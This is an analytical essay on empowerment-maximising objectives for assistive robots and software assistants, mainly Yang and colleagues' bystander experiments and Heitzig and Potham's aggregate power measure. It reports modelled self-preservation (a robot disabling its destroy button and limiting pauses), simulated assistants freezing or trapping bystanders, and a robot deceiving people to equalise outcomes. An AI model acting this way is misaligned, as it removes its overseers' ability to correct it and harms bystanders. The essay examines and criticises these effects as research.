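Another suggestion, from Da Costa and colleagues, is that a robot looking after somebody should set its horizon to its estimate of how far ahead that person plans. This robot would not interfere with a climber who lives for the day. But Da Costa and colleagues point out that people may also want protection from events they cannot foresee but would mind if they happened.

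Harm aversion also makes the robot less intrusive, if the default action is to leave her alone. If the robot bars the cliff, she loses 0.19 bits in the 90 per cent of cases where she would have survived, an expected harm of 0.17. She gains 3.81 bits in the other 10 per cent, an expected benefit of 0.38. A robot that gives harm more than about 2.3 times the weight of benefit therefore lets her climb. Richens and colleagues found a similar contrast with an imaginary assistant that manages Alice's investments. An assistant designed to avoid risk would reduce or even cancel her investment rather than make a trade that added a guaranteed $10 to her return. It could not distinguish losses it had caused from losses caused by the market. The harm-averse assistant never reduced her expected return.

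None of these changes makes the robot consider what the climber wants, but Kreps's formula would. Suppose she wants to go to the cliff 90 per cent of the time, and going where she wants is worth 1 in each period. Leaving her free is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 over two periods, and barring her from the cliff is worth 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The robot therefore lets her go, but it is no longer goal-agnostic.

A robot that only avoided leaving people with fewer options than if it did nothing would stand aside without knowing what a person wants. Unfortunately, it would also stand aside when somebody was about to walk into a hole they had not seen. John Stuart Mill discussed a similar pair of cases in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought others may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is not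 certain and the man is an adult in his right mind, Mill thought others should warn him and let him choose.

To follow Mill, a robot has to find out whether a person has noticed the danger and accepts it. It doesn't need to know why the climber wants to reach the top, so it needs to know much less than an assistant that infers goals. Often it could ask her. But its objective would also have to make it defer to her answer, and a robot that maximises her empowerment over two periods will block her way to the cliff even after she has told it she knows the risk.

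## Fairness when a robot affects several people

A robot holding the climber's rope can't hold anyone else's, and if it works only for her, its calculation leaves everyone else out. Most robots and software assistants will work among people they do not serve. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Claire Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that improves a manager's calendar by repeatedly booking the few available meeting rooms. The manager's coworkers are bystanders, and the assistant may have no information about them. Yang and colleagues wanted to know how often helping a user reduces a bystander's empowerment.

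### Bystanders in a small grid

The researchers simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each took the shortest route to a goal cell, and whenever one of them arrived, a new goal appeared somewhere else. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's effective empowerment (the variant that depends on how people actually behave) over three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind of assistant's reward depended on what happened to the bystander.

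The assistants had four levels of capability, and the researchers generated 100 layouts for each level. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
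| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows, but it is much too large for that in the last two. Both kinds of assistant worked in the same layouts, so the layouts alone cannot explain the bystander's losses. Goal-agnostic help harmed bystanders less when the assistant was powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, and so is less likely to hurt the bystander by accident. Sharing a floor probably also helps, because clearing space for one person often clears it for the other.

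Their explanation of the last row is less convincing. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because his movements were noise that interfered with the user's goal, and that the empowerment assistant had no reason to do this because its calculation already assumed he would move at random. But random movement near the user makes the results of the user's actions less predictable, which should make freezing him more attractive. The low figure may partly come from the comparison with an assistant that acts at random. If that assistant can freeze people, it will presumably freeze the bystander now and then, so he has less to lose when a trained assistant takes over.

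Yang and colleagues also examined the layouts where the bystander lost most, and found a different cause for each assistant. The first, which could push boxes but not pull them, moved boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The second, which could also pull boxes, built a narrow gap out of them and waited in it until the user came that way, though it did not learn this in every training run. The third left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. The fourth froze the bystander whenever he tried to move near the user.

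Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the baseline. The assistant did nothing to him, and he is no worse off than he would have been with an idle assistant. He counts as disempowered only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident. Most people would probably blame the assistant's designers for leaving him there, but they would be comparing it with a decent helper, not with one that moves boxes at random. Measured against a decent helper, the rates of disempowerment could be a good deal higher.

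The paper also contains a theorem about when disempowerment occurs. It calls an action a local trade-off if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with the baseline assistant. Let δ be the least that such an action costs the bystander, η how much more often the trained assistant chooses such actions over an episode, and ε the most that the bystander gains from everything else the assistant does differently. Then

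bystander's loss ≥ ηδ − ε

If the assistant makes four extra trade-offs in which the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits each, and the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits in other ways, he loses at least 0.5 bits overall. This is close to simple arithmetic, because the theorem assumes the size of the losses and gains. It does show that a room full of opportunities to harm bystanders is harmless if the assistant seldom takes them, but it can't be used to predict how often a given objective will lead an assistant to take them.

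The percentages don't apply to real rooms either. Every layout started with the user boxed in, so the experiment covers only situations where the user needs freeing. The simulated people never adapted or complained. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program let them choose the first of three steps and had everybody else, including the assistant, move at random. The estimate for a bystander can therefore be high even if the trained assistant would block him every time, as long as an assistant moving at random would usually let him past.

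### Adding the bystander's empowerment

The simplest remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

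Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable. The researchers gave both people equal weight, and they acknowledge that the method does not determine the right weights. They also point out that the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do, which would be difficult in a hospital corridor.

They attribute the idea to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but joint empowerment in that paper is a different quantity. It is the channel capacity from everybody's combined action to the next state of the world:

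joint empowerment = max over joint behaviour of I(S′; a₁, a₂, …, aₙ | s)

Van der Heiden and colleagues describe this as the empowerment of the group, treated as a single organism. They added it to the reward of simulated agents that shared one task, such as spreading out to cover several landmarks without colliding. It helped the agents stay responsive to each other when their partners changed their behaviour. In a task like that, it doesn't matter which agent has the control.

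How control is divided between a user and a bystander matters a great deal. If each of them controls one lamp, their joint empowerment is 2 bits, and so is the sum of their individual empowerments. Both quantities are still 2 bits if the user controls both lamps and the bystander controls none. A robot that maximises either quantity therefore has no reason to care how control is divided.

### A measure that favours those with least

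Heitzig and Potham wanted an objective that does depend on the division. They start from the measure of individual power that they proposed in place of channel capacity, the logarithm of the sum of C² over a person's possible goals. They call C the person's capability to attain a goal. It is 1 once the person has attained the goal. Before that,

C = γ · (average C one step later)

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. At γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in three steps has a C of 0.73. The average depends partly on how other people behave, which the robot averages over all the goals those others might have. Someone who can attain any of N goals for certain, ignoring delay, has an individual power I of log₂ N bits.

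To combine several people's power into one number, P, they use

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ determines how strongly the measure favours people with little power. At ξ = 1, a person who can attain N goals contributes 1/N to the sum. If two people can each attain four goals, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 1.

| Attainable goals | Sum of bits | P at ξ = 0.5 | P at ξ = 1 |
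|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 4 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 64 and 2 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.96 |

The first two divisions have the same sum of bits, and the third has a far higher sum. At ξ = 1, the equal division is best. As long as the other person could attain two goals, P would only approach 1, even if the better-off person could attain infinitely many.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, and three of these express most of its ethics:

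- Anonymity: P depends on how much power people have, but not on who has it.
- Inequality aversion: moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as their ranks do not reverse. Going from 8 and 2 goals to 4 and 4 moves one bit in this way. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.
- Limited trade-off: some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person could make up for them.

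Either of the last two axioms, together with more technical ones, is enough to fix the form of the equation. One technical axiom is that adding an all-powerful person leaves the score unchanged, so people who need no help don't affect it. Another is that P rises whenever anybody gains power and nobody loses any, so the robot never makes one person worse off merely to make people equal.

The axioms allow any ξ above zero. At ξ = 0.5, the formula ranks 64 and 2 goals above 4 and 4. The ranking reverses at about ξ = 0.95. The 2025 version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, requires ξ to be at least 1, and sets it to exactly 1, to protect a person's last choice between two things. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who already has at least two goals can justify taking that choice away.

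This protection fails in larger groups. Cutting one person from two goals to one adds 1/2 to the sum, while raising someone from eight goals to nine subtracts 1/72. The robot would therefore take away one person's last choice to give 37 others a ninth goal each. The 2026 paper shows that a ξ large enough that k ≤ 2^ξ − 1 protects the last choice against gains to k other people with two goals each. For a million people, ξ must be about 20. But at ξ = 20, the robot would cut a thousand people from 64 goals to four each if this raised one person from two goals to three.

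A sensible intermediate value may exist for a household or a small office, where the robot affects few people, but nobody has proposed a way to find one for a robot that works in a railway station.

### Obedience, correction and norms

Heitzig and Potham expect a robot with this objective to follow orders, let people correct it, respect social norms and hesitate before doing anything irreversible, without separate rules for any of these. The support for their predictions varies a lot.

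| Predicted behaviour | Support | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys, but asks for confirmation | a formula, partly solved numerically | one person, two possible goals, a robot that ignores the future |
| Binds itself to a course of action | proof | one perfectly rational person |
| Lets people pause it but not destroy it | approximations and numerical results | one person with a fixed chance of using each button |
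| Follows norms | argument, with a worked example | most people expect others to follow the norm |
| Hesitates over irreversible changes | argument, with a worked example | the robot gives weight to the future |
| Divides resources equally | proof for simple cases | power does not rise too steeply with resources |
| Fetches a key, unlocks a door and steps aside | simulation, five training runs | one person |

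The result about obedience comes from a model in which a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time. The robot chooses how often the person must confirm before it acts. If it obeys at once, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.891. One confirmation raises this to 0.964, and a second lowers it to 0.958 because of the delay, so the robot asks once. (The 2025 version arrived at two confirmations because its formula left out the delay in the first round of questions.)

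In this model, the robot has already committed to obeying in the end. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would choose to do so, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal. This argument is good when the order concerns one of many harmless goals, but weaker when obeying would greatly reduce the person's later power, as with an order to give away the car. A robot that gives weight to the future will also ask more often, since both options stay open while it keeps asking.

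The proof about commitments is the strongest result in the table. People can plan better if they know what the robot will do, so the robot gains by announcing its plan and binding itself to it. An empowerment objective gives the robot no such reason to commit, because it contains no model of what people believe. However, the proof covers only commitments that the robot cannot break. The dying owner with the letter needed the robot to have a reason to keep a promise it could break, and the proof does not provide one.

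In the model of correction, a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and the robot can disable either. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. Suppose the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot's discount is 0.99 per step. If there is a real chance that the person will destroy it, the robot accepts a pause button only when it expects to be paused for less than about one step in 11.

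The limit becomes stricter as the robot becomes more useful. If the person could attain only 50 goals without it, the same formula gives a limit of about one step in a hundred. The model also assumes that the robot helps. A faulty robot that wrongly predicts it is helping will disable the destroy button too, just when people most need it. Heitzig and Potham list the robot's refusal to be destroyed, and sometimes even to be paused, among the effects some people may find undesirable.

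The 2025 version works through an example of an irreversible choice, in which the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds one goal to the 100 they can already attain, and taking it leaves them with one. With a discount of 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it in any one step is below about one in a million. At ξ = 1, the 101st goal adds only 1/100 − 1/101, or about 0.0001, while the fall to a single goal subtracts 0.99. The limit also shrinks with the square of the number of goals a person already has. A robot like this would be even stricter with the climber than one that maximised her empowerment.

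The 2025 version uses driving as its example of a norm. Most drivers expect others to keep to the right, and collisions reduce people's power, so the robot keeps to the right too. If it meets a single driver who has no habit of keeping to either side, it commits to one side, and either side will do. This explains why a robot would follow conventions that help people coordinate. But a custom that servants step aside for their employers also prevents collisions in corridors, so the robot would have the same reason to follow it. Only the general preference for equal power would count against following that custom.

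The simulation in the last row involved one robot and one person in a small grid. Neither paper includes an experiment with a second person, so the formula for P, which deals with fairness, has never been tested, even in simulation. Heitzig and Potham have called for independent researchers to look for cases where the approach fails.

### People who mean harm

Some of the things people might want are bad for others. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, can each attain four goals, and the robot can give Ann a crowbar that would let her attain eight. One of the eight is to break into Ben's flat and put him in hospital, which would leave him unable to attain any of his goals. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot's aversion to inequality to make it especially reluctant to give people the means to hurt others, but they offer no formal analysis.

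We can check this with their formula. The robot averages Ann's behaviour over all the goals she might have, so if her eight goals are equally likely, it puts the chance of an attack at 1/8. This lowers Ben's capability for each of his four goals from 1 to 7/8. At ξ = 1 the sum becomes 1/8 + 1/(4 × (7/8)²) = 0.45, below the 0.5 without the crowbar, and P rises from 1 to 1.15, so the robot gives Ann the crowbar. It would refuse if the chance of an attack were above 18 per cent. A robot that maximised the expected sum of both people's empowerment, counting Ben's empowerment in hospital as 0 bits, would refuse only above 50 per cent. The new measure therefore protects Ben better, but not enough to keep him safe.

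The problem is worse if Ann has just announced that she is going to attack Ben. The robot doesn't know or form beliefs about anyone's actual goals, so it still treats all eight goals as equally likely. The engineers could give it a model of human behaviour in which people who make threats are more violent, whatever their goals. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns what people want. With either change, the robot would recognise Ann as dangerous.

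The ability to hurt Ben also counts towards Ann's power, because one of the assumptions is that every possible state of the world belongs to at least one possible goal, and "Ben is in hospital" is a possible state. An engineer could delete such goals from the list, but would have to decide which goals are malicious, and that is a moral judgement about what people may want.

Suppose the robot is now certain Ann will attack. If it can stop her by locking one door, which leaves her with three goals, the sum is 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58. If it lets her go ahead, the sum is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, so it locks the door. It also prefers the mildest restriction that works, as most people would. But if the only way to stop her is to lock her up with no goals left to choose between, the sum is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The robot then has no preference between confining Ann and letting her put Ben in hospital, because under anonymity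 the attacker's losses count as much as the victim's. Most people think Ann's intention to attack makes it permissible to restrain her, even if she loses as much as Ben would have.

### Who is on the list

The formula adds up the power of a set of people, so someone has to decide who belongs to it. Heitzig and Potham note that identifying who counts as human, and questions about population size, are likely to cause difficulties when the approach is applied on a very large scale. These difficulties already arise when the robot affects only three people.

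For two people who have four goals each, P is 1. If a third person with four goals joins them, P falls to 0.42, although nobody is worse off. This follows from the axiom that adding someone with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, so adding anyone with less power must lower it. A robot that dropped people from the calculation when they died could therefore raise P by killing them. To prevent this, the engineer has to keep the dead in the calculation with 0 bits, so that killing one of the three would lower P to −0.58.

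Future people raise the opposite difficulty. If they join the list at birth, every birth lowers P at that moment, which gives the household assistant another reason not to book the couple's appointment at the fertility clinic. Every birth raises P if they are already on the list with 0 bits, so the robot has a reason to book appointments for couples who haven't asked for one. Heitzig and Potham's model has a fixed set of people, so it doesn't address when future people should join the list.

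Anonymity does not extend over time, either, because another axiom requires the robot to prefer power that comes earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, people's situation a hundred years from now would have 37 per cent of the weight of people's situation today. Anybody who thinks that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant will reject that axiom, but the disagreement will not show in the behaviour of a robot that plans only a few minutes ahead.

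Both versions of the theory deal only with humans, so a household's dog would count for nothing. If an engineer added the dog, with two attainable goals against its owner's 64, giving it a third goal would subtract 1/6 from the sum, while nothing the robot could do for the owner would subtract more than 1/64. The robot would then put the dog before its owner in nearly everything.

A small child is in much the same position as the dog, but certainly belongs on the list. Giving a toddler priority seems right for safety. But the formula has no separate category for people who cannot yet decide for themselves. It treats a three-year-old who refuses to come away from the stove the same way it treats an adult, except to the extent that its model predicts the child will make more mistakes.

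The comparison between people also depends on how finely the engineer describes their goals. If one person's list has a separate goal for every piece of piano music and another's just has "play the piano", the first person appears more powerful, so the robot helps them less. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. One of their alternatives makes every possible state of the world a goal, so the engineer doesn't need to write a list but still has to decide how finely to divide up the world.

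### Whether the axioms supply the ethics

Channel capacity does not measure fairness, but the axioms partly make up for this by requiring the robot to be impartial and to help the worst off first. Both principles have a long history in moral philosophy. The ethics still comes from the people who chose the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham openly call the parameters normative. Someone who disagrees can at least see which axiom to dispute, which is harder when a robot has learnt its reward from examples.

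The axiom most worth disputing may be individualism, by which P depends only on how much power each person has, and not on how they came to have it. If Ann can attain eight goals because she spent years learning a trade, and Ben two because he has just gambled away his savings, the robot has the same reason to move power from Ann to Ben as it would if she had robbed him. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that whether a distribution is just depends on its history. Someone can think that a robot should return stolen property to a rich owner without going as far as Nozick.

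The same axiom makes the robot indifferent to whether people take turns. Suppose one sister's power corresponds to eight goals for ten years and the other's to two, and then they change places. P is 0.68 at every moment, just as it would be if the first sister were better off throughout. If the turns are short, the measure partly accounts for them, because each sister's power includes goals that she will be able to attain soon. An appendix to the 2026 paper describes an alternative that first combines each person's power over a lifetime. With suitable parameters, it gives the two arrangements different values.

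Impartial concern for the worst off can also lead the robot to deceive people. In an example from the 2025 version, two people can each insist on getting their way or give way. If one insists and the other gives way, the first is certain to reach their goal and the second has a 1/3 chance. If both give way, each has a 3/4 chance, and if both insist, each has a 1/6 chance. The robot does best by misleading each of them into believing that the other will insist. Both then give way, which makes the result more equal, and at ξ = 1 the sum falls from 10 to 3.6. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour, which amounts to adding a rule about honesty from outside.

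People who buy a robot will also expect it to work for them, but anonymity rules this out. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the robot helps its owner in the usual way but may not take any action that lowers everybody's long-term aggregate power below its present level. This would stop many assistants from standing on a bystander's goal or freezing him near the user. It would still permit those actions when enough other people gained. The assistant could also keep leaving the bystander in his corner, because the present level is measured with him already there.
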